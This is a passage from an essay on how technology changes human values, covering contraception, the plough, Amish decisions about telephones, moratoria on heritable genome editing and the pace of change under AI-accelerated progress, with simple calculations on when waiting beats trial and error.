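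The new definition did not settle the matter permanently. Surgeons also take organs from donors whose circulation has stopped irreversibly. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (2026) describes a recent method, normothermic regional perfusion, in which surgeons restore circulation to parts of the donor's body after death is declared, to keep the organs healthy. In one version, they also clamp the vessels that lead to the brain. The method has renewed the debate because it is awkward to call the loss of circulation irreversible and then partly reverse it.

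### Sex after the pill

American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut the risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 percent a year to less than 5 percent. That removed one important reason for the taboo on sex outside marriage, and the taboo largely disappeared.

Some of this change needn't have involved new values. People already wanted sexual intimacy, and many objected to sex outside marriage because of its risks. Once those risks fell, the same values could lead them to a different conclusion, much as Davies's tiger hunter might go hunting if the law changed. People who had other grounds for the taboo, such as Catholic Church authorities, kept their objections. Over time attitudes also changed directly, and many people who no longer feared pregnancy stopped thinking that sex outside marriage was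 shameful.

The economist Marina Adshade argues that the new sexual norm also weakened the stigma on having children outside marriage, which nobody had planned. In her account, some people followed the norm without using contraception, or used it and were unlucky, and the stigma faded as births outside marriage became more common. Rough arithmetic shows how such births could increase. Suppose contraception cut the risk of pregnancy from 85 percent to 5 percent for everyone. Pregnancies outside marriage would then rise only if the number of people having sex outside marriage grew more than seventeenfold. But if one person in ten used no contraception, the average risk would be 13 percent, and growth of about six and a half times would be enough. About two thirds of the pregnancies would be among those who used no contraception.

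The pill is the standard example of what *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) calls the Simple Change Model. On this model, nearly everyone in a society gives up one set of values, such as chastity and fidelity, and adopts another, such as sexual freedom. In their earlier paper, Nickel and his colleagues raised three concerns about explaining moral upheaval as the replacement of one moral routine by another. People can change routines easily, as when they move from the country to the city. A technology can also deeply unsettle people before anyone has used it. And new norms can develop alongside old ones, as when users of Google Glass, a camera worn like spectacles, developed ideas of privacy that differed from the prevailing one.

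Nickel and colleagues think the missing element is a period of moral uncertainty, when people don't know which values apply to their situation or how to apply them. Different groups are uncertain about different things. In the 1960s, students and staff at a Californian university debated whether its health service should provide contraception to students. Doctors disagreed about whether it counted as medical treatment when patients wanted it for social reasons. Many Black American women distrusted birth control programmes because of slavery and coercive clinics, but they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. Nickel concludes that many African Americans, like many evangelicals, started from different values and ended up with different ones, so an account that mentions only the move from chastity to freedom leaves them out.

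Values can also change without anyone giving one up. Nickel's example is a teenager in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to value anonymity and open access. He had no earlier values about life online to replace. A society's values can change this way as one generation succeeds another, without anyone choosing between old and new values. The gradual decline of mourning in the story of the grief drug would be partly like this, because the grandchildren never had the old customs.

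Even people who did change may be unable to say why. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s and absorbed many racist and homophobic attitudes. He can't remember any moment when he gave them up, and he thinks social structure mainly explains the change. Nickel replies that individual experience still matters, and cites fieldwork in which women in Jordan talked through their confusion about courtship and marriage during rapid modernisation. Nickel may be right about these women, but Pleasants's case makes it harder to judge historical changes by whether they worked through reasons, because few people would call his change corruption even though he can't identify the reasons that moved him.

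### How long do the effects last?

Case studies provide little evidence of how long a technology's influence lasts. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that the plough shaped gender roles. Ploughing takes more strength than digging with a hoe, so where farmers ploughed, men tended to do the fieldwork and women worked at home. Beliefs about where women belonged may have followed. Alesina and colleagues found that the descendants of ploughing societies have less equal attitudes about gender today, and that fewer of the women take part in paid work, politics and business.

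The causation behind this correlation could have run the other way, since societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to take up the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used differences in whether soil and climate suited the crops that benefit most from ploughing. Those differences don't depend on anyone's view of women, and estimates based on them supported the original finding. But this method assumes that the land affected attitudes only through the plough. If land suited to those crops also made societies richer or more hierarchical, some of the estimated effect may have come from wealth or hierarchy.

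*On the Origins of Gender Roles* also looks at the children of immigrants. Among those born and raised in the same country, children whose ancestors came from societies that used the plough held less equal beliefs about gender. Shared laws and labour markets can't easily explain this difference, so families probably passed the beliefs on. The results are averages and don't show what any particular family believes, and Alesina and colleagues caution against concluding that only history matters.

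Hardly any of these children can have used a plough. A value that suited one kind of farming had outlived that farming and survived migration to an industrial country. This should reassure people who fear that every new machine destroys old values. But it also challenges the view that values deserve respect because they have lasted. This one lasted because parents handed it down, and there is no sign that anyone first asked whether it still made sense.

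The World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, shows a similar mixture of change and persistence. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker analysed three waves of the survey covering 65 societies. Economic development was associated with a shift from absolute norms towards tolerance, trust and political participation. But historically Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian and communist societies continued to differ in ways that development didn't explain. These results can't isolate the effect of technology, because the three waves covered less than twenty years and development brings schooling and city life as well as new machines. But they are evidence against the idea that modern societies are all heading for the same values.

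### The argument from competition

Everyone in these cases still had to earn a living, raise children and get on with the neighbours. Values that helped with this had a good chance of surviving. Kaj Sotala argues in *Technology will destroy human nature* that future technology could take this advantage away.

His model is a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. The RNA no longer had to infect anything or build a protective coat, and the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the strand had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

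Sotala thinks that humans love stories, friendship and music because they evolved under constraints that made these traits useful, or at least not too harmful to keep. Technology may loosen those constraints. People might link their brains until they were no longer separate persons, or edit their desires. Someone who adjusted her brain to feel slightly better might then find permanent bliss less objectionable, and so adjust it further. This is the chain of approvals again, but here people who refuse the changes may lose out to those who accept them.

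Sotala takes two of his scenarios from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, people hire outside programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their personal decisions, until no conscious experience is left. In the other, people can copy minds, so employers copy only the best workers. Activities such as humour, love, games and parenting give life much of its meaning and were adaptive in the past, but Bostrom questions whether we have grounds to expect them to remain so. He suggests that endless drudgery may be fitter. Some researchers have a related fear about AI, that people will gradually lose power as economies and states stop needing them.

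The argument requires that groups differ in their values, that they pass these values on, and that some values lead to faster growth. It doesn't require anyone to want this outcome. Suppose 99 percent of a population spends some of its resources on music and friendship and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other 1 percent spends everything on growth and grows by 3 percent. The second group will be the majority after about 470 years and more than 99 percent after a thousand. The first group never shrinks in number in this example, but if land and energy are limited, the second will eventually be able to outbid it for them.

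It is much less certain that the real world resembles the example. One of Sotala's readers objected that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction from Spiegelman's RNA. The dish was also a very unusual environment, because it supplied everything the RNA needed and contained no trading partners or threats. Honesty, loyalty and perhaps even a sense of humour may continue to help where success depends on other people. But this would preserve only the valuable traits that happen to be useful, and Sotala worries about losing the others.

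Another objection is that intelligent beings, unlike RNA, can plan. The music lovers could notice that they were falling behind, live like their rivals for a few centuries, and devote the resources they gained to music later. If so, competition would no longer determine which values won, and the future would depend on the values people held when they adopted this strategy.

The plan works only if the music lovers' descendants still care about music. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of keeping that aim, and nobody who loses it gets it back, the chance that it lasts twenty generations is only about 36 percent. They could raise that chance by supervising their children more closely and avoiding unfamiliar ideas, but both would slow them down. Rivals who didn't mind what their descendants valued could experiment more freely. But a group that changed at random with every generation would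 have no lasting traits for selection to favour. Competition may therefore favour some stability of values, but less than the music lovers need.

AI systems might be able to copy their goals more exactly than parents can, which would make the plan more realistic. But a system that redesigned itself would have to check that each new version kept the old goal, and that check could be hardest when the redesign was most profitable. It seems an open question whether competition will ever stop shaping values entirely. Even if it doesn't, early choices could still matter, because a trait's success depends largely on how others respond to it. For example, a society in which everyone punishes cheats and one in which everyone cheats may both be stable.

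The economist Robin Hanson, who also opposes proposals for a long reflection, has nearly the opposite worry, that cultures now face too little selection. In his account, there were once many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Today there are a few very large ones, and peace and wealth protect them from the consequences of their mistakes, while their norms change faster than before. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and expects it to make cultures less able to sustain themselves. His main evidence is that birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below the level needed to replace the population.

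The cultural drift Hanson describes could eventually bring selection back. Suppose that in each generation a majority shrinks by a third while an insular religious minority, at first one person in a thousand, doubles. If none of its children left, the minority would outnumber the rest after seven generations, or roughly two centuries. But many might leave, and birth rates can change unexpectedly. Hanson also judges a culture by whether it can sustain itself, but a culture can do that without being good. The decline of the attitudes that came with the plough may have lowered birth rates, but that would hardly be a reason to revive those attitudes.

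### What coordination would have to do

People could agree to limit competition that threatens what they value. Danaher and Sætra give the small example of countries that have made it illegal for employers to expect replies to email outside working hours. Without such a law, a worker who ignored messages in the evening might lose a promotion to a colleague who answered them. When the law binds everyone, workers can have dinner in peace without falling behind, and firms can still compete in other ways.

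Bostrom similarly argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination to change what evolution rewards. This might require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Sotala suggests that a singleton could be an AI or a group of uploaded minds. It need not be a tyrant or even a conventional government. Instead of banning growth, it could tax the group that gave up music until that group lost its advantage.

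To work, such an agency would have to reach everyone, since any group it missed could keep growing until it was too strong to control. It would need to detect changes inside minds or machines, which is much harder than counting emails. It would also have to prevent the same competition among its own officials. If those who neglected their families always won promotion, the agency would end up run by people who cared little for what it was meant to protect. Sotala expects all such efforts to fail.

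An agency strong enough to hold back selection for thousands of years would be dangerous, because it could lock in whatever list of values it protected. If it instead protected people's ability to reconsider their values, it would have to let those values change and judge which changes were growth and which were drift.

Partial coordination may be more realistic and could still achieve a lot. If a tax removed nine tenths of the faster group's advantage, that group would grow by 2.1 percent a year instead of 3, and would take about 4,700 years instead of 470 to become the majority. Even an imperfect, temporary tax could give people much longer to decide what they wanted to keep, and they could still replace whoever enforced it.

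## Why deliberate before a change instead of correcting it afterwards?

Extra time to decide is useful only if deliberation teaches people something they couldn't learn more easily by trying the change. People usually act first and correct their mistakes later, so anyone who wants them to settle a question before acting has to explain why this case is different.

### Jonas's case for caution

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave one reason to deliberate first in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). People used to judge an action by comparing it with earlier ones, but modern technology can alter the whole world, and the past is a poor guide to actions on that scale. Jonas concluded that nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books).

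The word "essence" makes this more than a rule against extinction. A drug that left everyone alive and content could still break the rule if it removed something a life needs to be properly human. The reference site Philopedia gives his best-known formulation, which is to act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth.

Jonas called his method for finding out what is at stake the "heuristics of fear". He thought people often notice what they value only when they imagine losing it, so they should picture the possible losses vividly. When forecasts conflict, they should give more weight to the bad ones. His reason was that people can do without an improvement but can't recover from a total loss, not that disaster is always likely.

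If a change would affect people's values, they can judge it by their current values only beforehand. The thought of shrugging at his wife's death might appal a man before he takes a drug that dulls grief, but not afterwards.

But we can't tell from fear alone whether what we might lose is essential or merely familiar. The man who despised foreigners would have dreaded growing fond of them, but he was better off once he had. Jonas's rule also gives little guidance when refusing a technology is dangerous too, as refusing a vaccine might be during a deadly epidemic. Critics of the precautionary principle, which many writers trace to Jonas, often make the same complaint. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) examines the link between Jonas and the principle.

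Some critics have also called Jonas an authoritarian because he suggested that tyranny and a "noble lie" might be necessary to stop an ecological crisis. His defenders reply that he meant to frighten people into changing course while they still had a choice. Even so, fear strong enough to make people deliberate can also lead them to let someone else decide.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People can most easily stop a technology when they know least about it. David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. Early on, nobody knows enough about the harm a technology will do to justify restricting it. By the time the harm is apparent, control is expensive and slow because other things depend on the technology. In the story of the grief drug, employers would have cut bereavement leave by then, and mourners who gave up the drug might lose their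 jobs.

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that would be cheap to correct, instead of trying harder to predict the future. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he used "control cost" to mean the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. It tends to be high for technologies that come in large units, take a long time to build and need specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. If nobody could estimate the control cost in advance, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because less money would be wasted if the decision was wrong. A country with many small power stations can close one that turns out badly, but it gives up the savings from building a few large ones.

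Collingridge also warned that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. For example, energy planners expect demand to grow and build extra capacity just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which seems to confirm the forecast. Expert advice may not correct this, since experts often work for the organisations that favour the existing technology. Genus and Stirling point out that he never said how to identify the people a technology would affect, or how to make sure they had any influence.

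David Collingridge, who posed the dilemma, therefore favored trial and error and thought people should avoid decisions they couldn't take in small steps. But his dilemma assumes that harmful consequences eventually become apparent, and people who have stopped caring about what they lost may never count it as a harm.

### The case for trial and error

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in a 1955 essay that people can't separate useful techniques from dangerous ones in advance (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). He thought that most first guesses about the effects of technological changes were wrong, and that the only safety lay in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". If he was right, it is doubtful that deliberation can sort good changes from bad ones, at least when it comes long before the change.

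The journalist Katie Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, describes the first use in a patient of base editing, a technique that changes a single letter of DNA. In a 2022 trial, doctors used it to modify the immune cells of a British teenager with leukaemia after exhausting all other options. Eight more children and two adults have since had the treatment. Discussion alone couldn't have told the doctors whether it would help the teenager, and she couldn't wait for a wider debate. The edits also weren't heritable, so a mistake would have affected only her.

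Delay does harm that is easy to overlook. Nobody can list the people who would have been saved by a treatment that arrives ten years late, whereas people injured by a treatment can be identified. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post by a critic of pre-emptive control, adds that governments have become less able to adapt to technological change. An early restriction may therefore become entrenched and outlast the reasons for it.

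Nielsen admires von Neumann's argument but worries about technologies that allow no second attempt. He calls simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage "recipes for ruin". Trial and error works only if people survive their errors and can still recognise them as errors.

### What waiting is worth

A calculation shows how much depends on that second condition. Suppose a society is considering a drug that alters people's attachments. The drug has a 0.7 probability of being good, worth +10, and a 0.3 probability of being bad, worth −20. Refusing it is worth 0, and the society has three other choices.

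- It can adopt the drug irreversibly, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- It can wait until it knows whether the drug is good, and adopt it only if it is. If the delay costs 1, this is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.
- It can try the drug and stop if it proves bad. If a failed trial costs 2 in total, including the harm done in the meantime, this is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4.

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. If delay itself caused no loss, waiting would be worth 7, which is 6 more than irreversible adoption. The whole gain comes from avoiding a 0.3 chance of losing 20. The trial also keeps the choice open and loses slightly less than waiting does, so von Neumann's advice looks right.

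Now let q be the chance that a bad drug also stops people from recognising that it is bad. If that happens, they don't end the trial, and they lose 20 instead of 2. The trial is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × [(1 − q) × 2 + q × 20] = 6.4 − 5.4q.

Waiting is still worth 6, because the people who wait haven't taken the drug. Although a trial looks low-risk and reversible, waiting is the better choice once q, the chance that users of a bad drug would come to approve of it, exceeds 0.4 ÷ 5.4, or about one in thirteen.

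Waiting may not reveal the answer, though. If it does so only half the time, and the society otherwise runs the trial after waiting, then waiting is worth −1 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (6.4 − 5.4q) = 5.7 − 2.7q. That is more than an immediate trial is worth once q exceeds about 0.26.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Try now | 6.4 | 5.86 | 3.7 | 1 |
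| Wait, and always learn the answer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, and learn it half the time | 5.7 | 5.43 | 4.35 | 3 |

When q is 1, the trial is worth exactly as much as irreversible adoption, because people are free to stop but never want to. The obedient man, for example, never wanted a reversal, though his clinic offered them free for life.

The numbers are invented, so the exact thresholds matter less than what changes them. If the loss from delay were 3 instead of 1, waiting would be worth 4 even if it always revealed the answer, and q would have to exceed 0.44 for waiting to beat the trial. If the loss were more than 6, waiting would be worse than adopting the drug irreversibly. If the loss stayed at 1 but waiting revealed the answer less than one time in six, waiting would never beat the trial, even with q at 1. Entrenchment increases the loss from a failed trial. Once that loss exceeds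 about 3.3, waiting beats the trial even if everyone would recognise a bad drug.

Jonas would object to valuing the bad outcome at −20. If it were a loss of 2,000, a q of about one in 1,500 would be enough to favour waiting. When the possible loss is vast, this calculation gives roughly the same answer as his rule. But the answer then depends on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well in the early stage Collingridge described.

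The calculation also assumes that people who wait judge correctly. They might reject a good drug because it is unfamiliar, or because, as Paul argues about transformative experiences, they can't tell what life with it would be like. If they wrongly rejected one good drug in ten, waiting would be worth 5.3 instead of 6, and q would have to exceed about 0.2 to justify waiting. So the argument for waiting depends on whether the drug would distort people's judgment more than unfamiliarity does.

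People who haven't taken the drug assigned the −20, and its users might score the same outcome at +10. The calculation also adds everyone's gains and losses together, although the people who lose from a delay are often not the people it protects.

### How Amish churches decide

Amish churches have been making such decisions for more than a century. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* notes that the Amish refuse television, radio and personal computers outright but readily buy gas grills and shop tools. Wetmore writes in *Amish Technology* (2007) that they expect each technology to reinforce their traditions as well as conform to them.

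A church district of about sixteen to twenty households usually makes the decision. The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains that members review the district's rules twice a year, before communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, although the bishop manages the agenda and can delay a proposal or ignore quiet experiments. Anyone who wants a change must always justify it. In practice, members often try things the rules don't cover, and the church may ask them to stop months or years later.

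The Amish also watch what a technology does to their neighbours before they decide whether to use it, according to *We’re becoming a bit more Amish*, from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University. Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises Wetmore's article, quotes an Amish man who thought cars had destroyed family life by letting young people drive off to town for a good time. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, says the ban on owning cars is meant to keep communities close-knit. Members may still ride in someone else's car, which gives them some of the benefit but keeps them dependent on others because they have to ask.

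The Amish also correct mistakes afterwards, as they did with telephones. Early in the twentieth century, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed home telephones. Gossip over the lines caused several quarrels, and in 1910 the households collectively disconnected them. Families then put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. This was a successful reversible trial. The telephones had damaged relations between neighbours but had not stopped people from minding the damage, so q was low. Few Amish businesses or institutions can have depended on home telephones yet, so the change was also easy to reverse.

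Mobile phones have been harder. Building contractors began using them in the early 1990s on sites without landlines, and many churches might have gradually accepted them if the phones hadn't acquired cameras and internet access. In 2014, an Amish businessman who had given up his own phone spoke to young people in Lancaster, many of whom had phones, as did many of their parents. He argued that people can't consistently make good choices alone and need the community's judgment. A phone makes their choices private, so the community can no longer see them to judge them. In the calculation's terms, he thought the phone raised q.

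Some districts compromised by having members replace their mobile phones with wireless home telephones, which they could carry to a building site but not use for texting or the internet. When Nolt wrote in 2015, most Amish communities still hadn't settled the question.

Amish business owners bear much of the burden of delaying new technology. Some advertise that they will be standing by an outdoor phone from 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning. The 2009 recession increased competition for customers and strengthened the case for mobile phones. Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013) reports that churches have been adopting technology faster as more members go into business. The burden also falls on children, who have no vote until they are baptised and whose schools have little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump.

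An Amish district loses little by waiting and can still learn a lot, because millions of other people are already driving cars and using smartphones. Those people bear the burden of trying the technology first. If every society waited, there would be no one to learn from. The Amish method is therefore good evidence that a community can deliberate about technology and change its mind, but weaker evidence that the whole world could.

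### Moratoria on heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing is closer to the worldwide case. It changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, and children born from them may pass the change on to their descendants. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he said he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists condemned him, and in 2019 he received a three-year prison sentence. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is no proof the protection worked. The girls had no say in the editing, and they bear whatever risk it created.

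In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using gene editing to create children. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who helped develop the CRISPR editing method. According to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019), they thought five years "might be appropriate" and suggested that an international body, perhaps under the World Health Organization, discuss any country's plan to allow a particular edit. Countries would make the pledge voluntarily and keep the right to decide for themselves. Yeager reports in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* that the US National Institutes of Health and several national academies supported the call. The Transmitter's *Prominent scientists call for ban on human gene editing* notes that the call included no explicit penalties.

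Some opponents of heritable editing thought the time was being wasted. Project Syndicate's *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* criticized scientists and bioethicists for turning to planning how to go ahead when the case against it was still strong. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, questioned whether a moratorium or binding law was practical and considered an informed consensus that could adapt as knowledge changed.

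A five-year moratorium starting from the first call would have ended in 2024. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for another ten years. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) said that the technique was unsafe, that it met no compelling medical need, and that the world lacked the necessary regulation and ethical consensus. The organisations also wanted stronger legal bans and no funding or academic credit for unsanctioned work. They repeated the call that November, after reports that companies were trying to commercialise embryo editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) warned that such ventures could undermine public trust in all genetic medicine. These organisations know the field well, but their members also have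 an interest in protecting their own treatments from a scandal.

Researchers have learned more about the risks of editing human embryos in the meantime. Earlier editing methods cut both strands of DNA, which could cause large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. In June 2026, teams led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli at Columbia reported that base editing of human embryos made such damage less likely. Amander Clark, a biologist who took no part in either study, told Katie Hunt that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing was a non-starter. Both teams still found unintended edits, and embryos in which only some cells carried the intended edit. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) cited the speed of this progress as a reason for a temporary moratorium.

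Waiting can't answer every question about safety. Doctors can test a few cells from an embryo, but checking every cell would destroy it. ISCT wants safety data from several generations of monkeys or apes first, and admits that the results might not carry over to humans. The ethicist Laurie Zoloth observed that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child.

The trial would also be hard to reverse. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular methods of undoing an edit would weaken the case for prohibition. Such methods could protect later generations from a mistake, but they would help the first child less, because undoing the edit wouldn't undo an illness it had already caused or its effects on the child's early life.

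The delay does little harm to most couples, because clinics can test embryos and transfer a healthy one. If both parents carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75 percent chance of being unaffected, so the chance that five embryos are all affected is about one in a thousand. The delay harms the very few couples who want a child related to both of them but whose embryos would all inherit a serious disorder. Neither moratorium proposal offers these couples anything in return for waiting.

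If gene editing only prevents disease, there is little danger that it will change the values people use to judge it, since parents would still recognise a sick child. The danger could be greater if editing spread from treatment to enhancement, as Zoloth fears. People who grew up in a world where parents chose their children's traits might not understand why anyone had objected. Such enhancement is still a distant prospect, because researchers don't know which genetic variants to edit to change intelligence or personality. For now, the case for waiting rests mainly on safety and on the child's inability to consent.

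By November 2026, no global moratorium on heritable genome editing was legally binding. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call for a ten-year moratorium has no legal force and is meant to guide national lawmakers. About 70 countries have laws against heritable editing and no country's law explicitly permits it, so in many countries the law is unclear or silent. In South Africa, the national research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates asked for wider consultation. A national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision. One participant, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar, argued that reproductive autonomy covers the choice to edit, so the state would have to justify any restriction. An Amish church instead places the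 burden of proof on the change.

The calls for a moratorium came mostly from scientists and industry bodies, although they asked for public discussion. In August 2026, Devyn Smith and Tim Hunt repeated the call for a ten-year moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, partly because inclusive public dialogue had still not adequately addressed the ethical questions, more than seven years after the first proposal to use a pause for such dialogue. Hunt headed the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine when it issued the 2025 call. An Amish district has a meeting at which its members must take up the question, and another about six months later. Nobody has the authority to call such a meeting for the whole world, so another ten years could show whether embryo editing is safe without bringing people any closer to deciding whether they want it.

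## How fast, and in what order, should changes come?

A moratorium only postpones a change. If people decide they want the change, they still have to choose how large the first step should be, how long to wait before the second, and which changes should come first.

The most explicit rules come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), he advised authors and futurists on how to imagine a utopia that people would enjoy. He wanted people to become more intelligent no faster than they could integrate their new intelligence. He thought anyone hoping to improve people's lives should first consider what changing their surroundings could achieve, because tampering with minds is harder and ethically riskier. If minds had to change, he preferred small changes to big ones.

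Yudkowsky also set a minimum speed. He thought that learning is fun, but that someone who generalises quickly soon finds that new challenges resemble old ones. Over a very long life, people would get bored unless they became intelligent enough to understand harder challenges. They would also need more intelligence to make sense of their accumulated experiences. So never changing has a downside too, even for someone who likes her present self.

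Another of his laws illustrates the rule about surroundings. Most people would dislike living alongside vastly superior minds that made them unnecessary. A designer could alter people's emotions so that they no longer objected, or could keep the superior minds out of human affairs, which is the option the rule favours. For bereavement, the rule would favour giving widowers longer leave and more company before trying any drug against grief.

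But leaving minds alone doesn't always protect what people value. The robots that replaced Danaher's surgeon changed only her surroundings, but she still lost her life's work. New surroundings can also change minds eventually, as the plough seems to have done. The rule's main advantage is that people can at first judge the new surroundings with the minds they already have.

### Are brains too delicate to improve?

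Yudkowsky argued for small steps partly on biological grounds. He argued that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so improving one part can upset the rest. His example was Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with the condition are extremely sociable, and as children they show little fear of strangers. They often speak fluently but have great difficulty with arithmetic and shapes.

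The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributed some of these traits to the frontal lobes. The syndrome largely spares these lobes while other parts of the brain are smaller, so their signals may have too much influence. If he is right, enlarging a healthy woman's frontal lobes to make her cleverer might also change whom she trusts. Practice might explain the fluent speech, since children do more of what they are good at, but it would hardly explain the lack of fear.

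Yudkowsky expected the danger to grow with each change to a person's brain. Evolution has tested human brains only within a narrow range, and each change takes a brain further outside it. A fifth change could fail even if the first four worked well together. Some kinds of madness might take years to appear, and a person might not notice if her goals shifted only slightly each time.

Critics reply that brains are more robust than this. People with severe brain damage sometimes learn to compensate, and a region that has lost its old function can take on another. A brain might therefore adapt to slightly larger frontal lobes within a few years and then be ready for another small increase. Some of the limits on evolution also no longer apply. Caesarean sections allow babies to be born with heads too large for the birth canal, and many people now have plenty of food for a brain that uses more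 energy. Evolution also favoured traits that helped people leave descendants, but people want other things from their minds too.

These are good reasons to think gradual enhancement could leave people healthy, but they don't show that people would keep their values. A brain that adapts well to a new structure could also adapt well to new desires, and that change wouldn't show up as damage on any medical test. A commenter on *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* noted that it isn't obvious how to make a mind, human or AI, more intelligent while maintaining its preferences.

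Gradual change also requires every intermediate stage to work. Yudkowsky's essay *Changing Emotions* imagines a man who wants a woman's brain as well as a woman's body. If the change happened overnight, Yudkowsky thought, the woman who woke up would be someone else. If it happened slowly, someone would have to design the intermediate brains, none of which evolution had tested. To make sense of her memories, the woman might also need to keep her old circuits alongside the new ones, which would make the finished brain more complex than any existing man's or woman's.

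A transgender woman objected in the comments that the essay treats gendered behaviour as hard-wired. In her experience, gender identity works like any other social identity. If so, Yudkowsky chose a poor example, but intermediate stages could still cause trouble for anyone who wanted to add a new emotion or greatly enlarge part of the brain. A summary of the essay, reposted as *[SEQ RERUN] Changing Emotions*, recommends making such changes with superintelligent help, and slowly and conservatively even then.

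### A backlog of change

Yudkowsky didn't say how to calculate a safe speed, but a simple model shows what it would depend on. Suppose people have absorbed a change once they know how to live with it and have decided whether they want to. If changes arrive at rate r and people absorb them at rate c, the backlog after t years is

(r − c)t.

This holds as long as r is at least c, since nobody can absorb a change before it arrives. We can measure both rates in years' worth of change at the historical pace. If people have kept up so far, r and c have both been 1 and there is no backlog.

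MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that technological progress could soon speed up sharply. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work done by humans. They expect at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers. If people still absorbed change at the historical rate, they would absorb only 10 years' worth in that decade, leaving a backlog of at least 90 years' worth.

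If change then stopped, people would need another 90 years to catch up. If it instead returned to its old pace, they would never catch up, because new changes would arrive as fast as they absorbed the old ones.

To illustrate rapid change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

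About thirteen years passed between Fisher's report on comatose patients and the Harvard committee's criteria for brain death. If change had come ten times as fast, doctors would have had about sixteen months to decide when a patient was dead, while also dealing with the period's other inventions.

If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, the same events would simply happen sooner. The danger comes from speeding up technology while people still think and talk at the same pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

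The figure of 90 years is very rough. It counts changes that people never have to absorb because something else replaces them first. Someone who never learned to use a fax machine, for example, can still use email. The figure also gives every change equal weight, although failing to understand one weapon might be worse than failing to understand a thousand household gadgets. And in the model, people absorb change at the same rate however far behind they are, although in reality they might give up.

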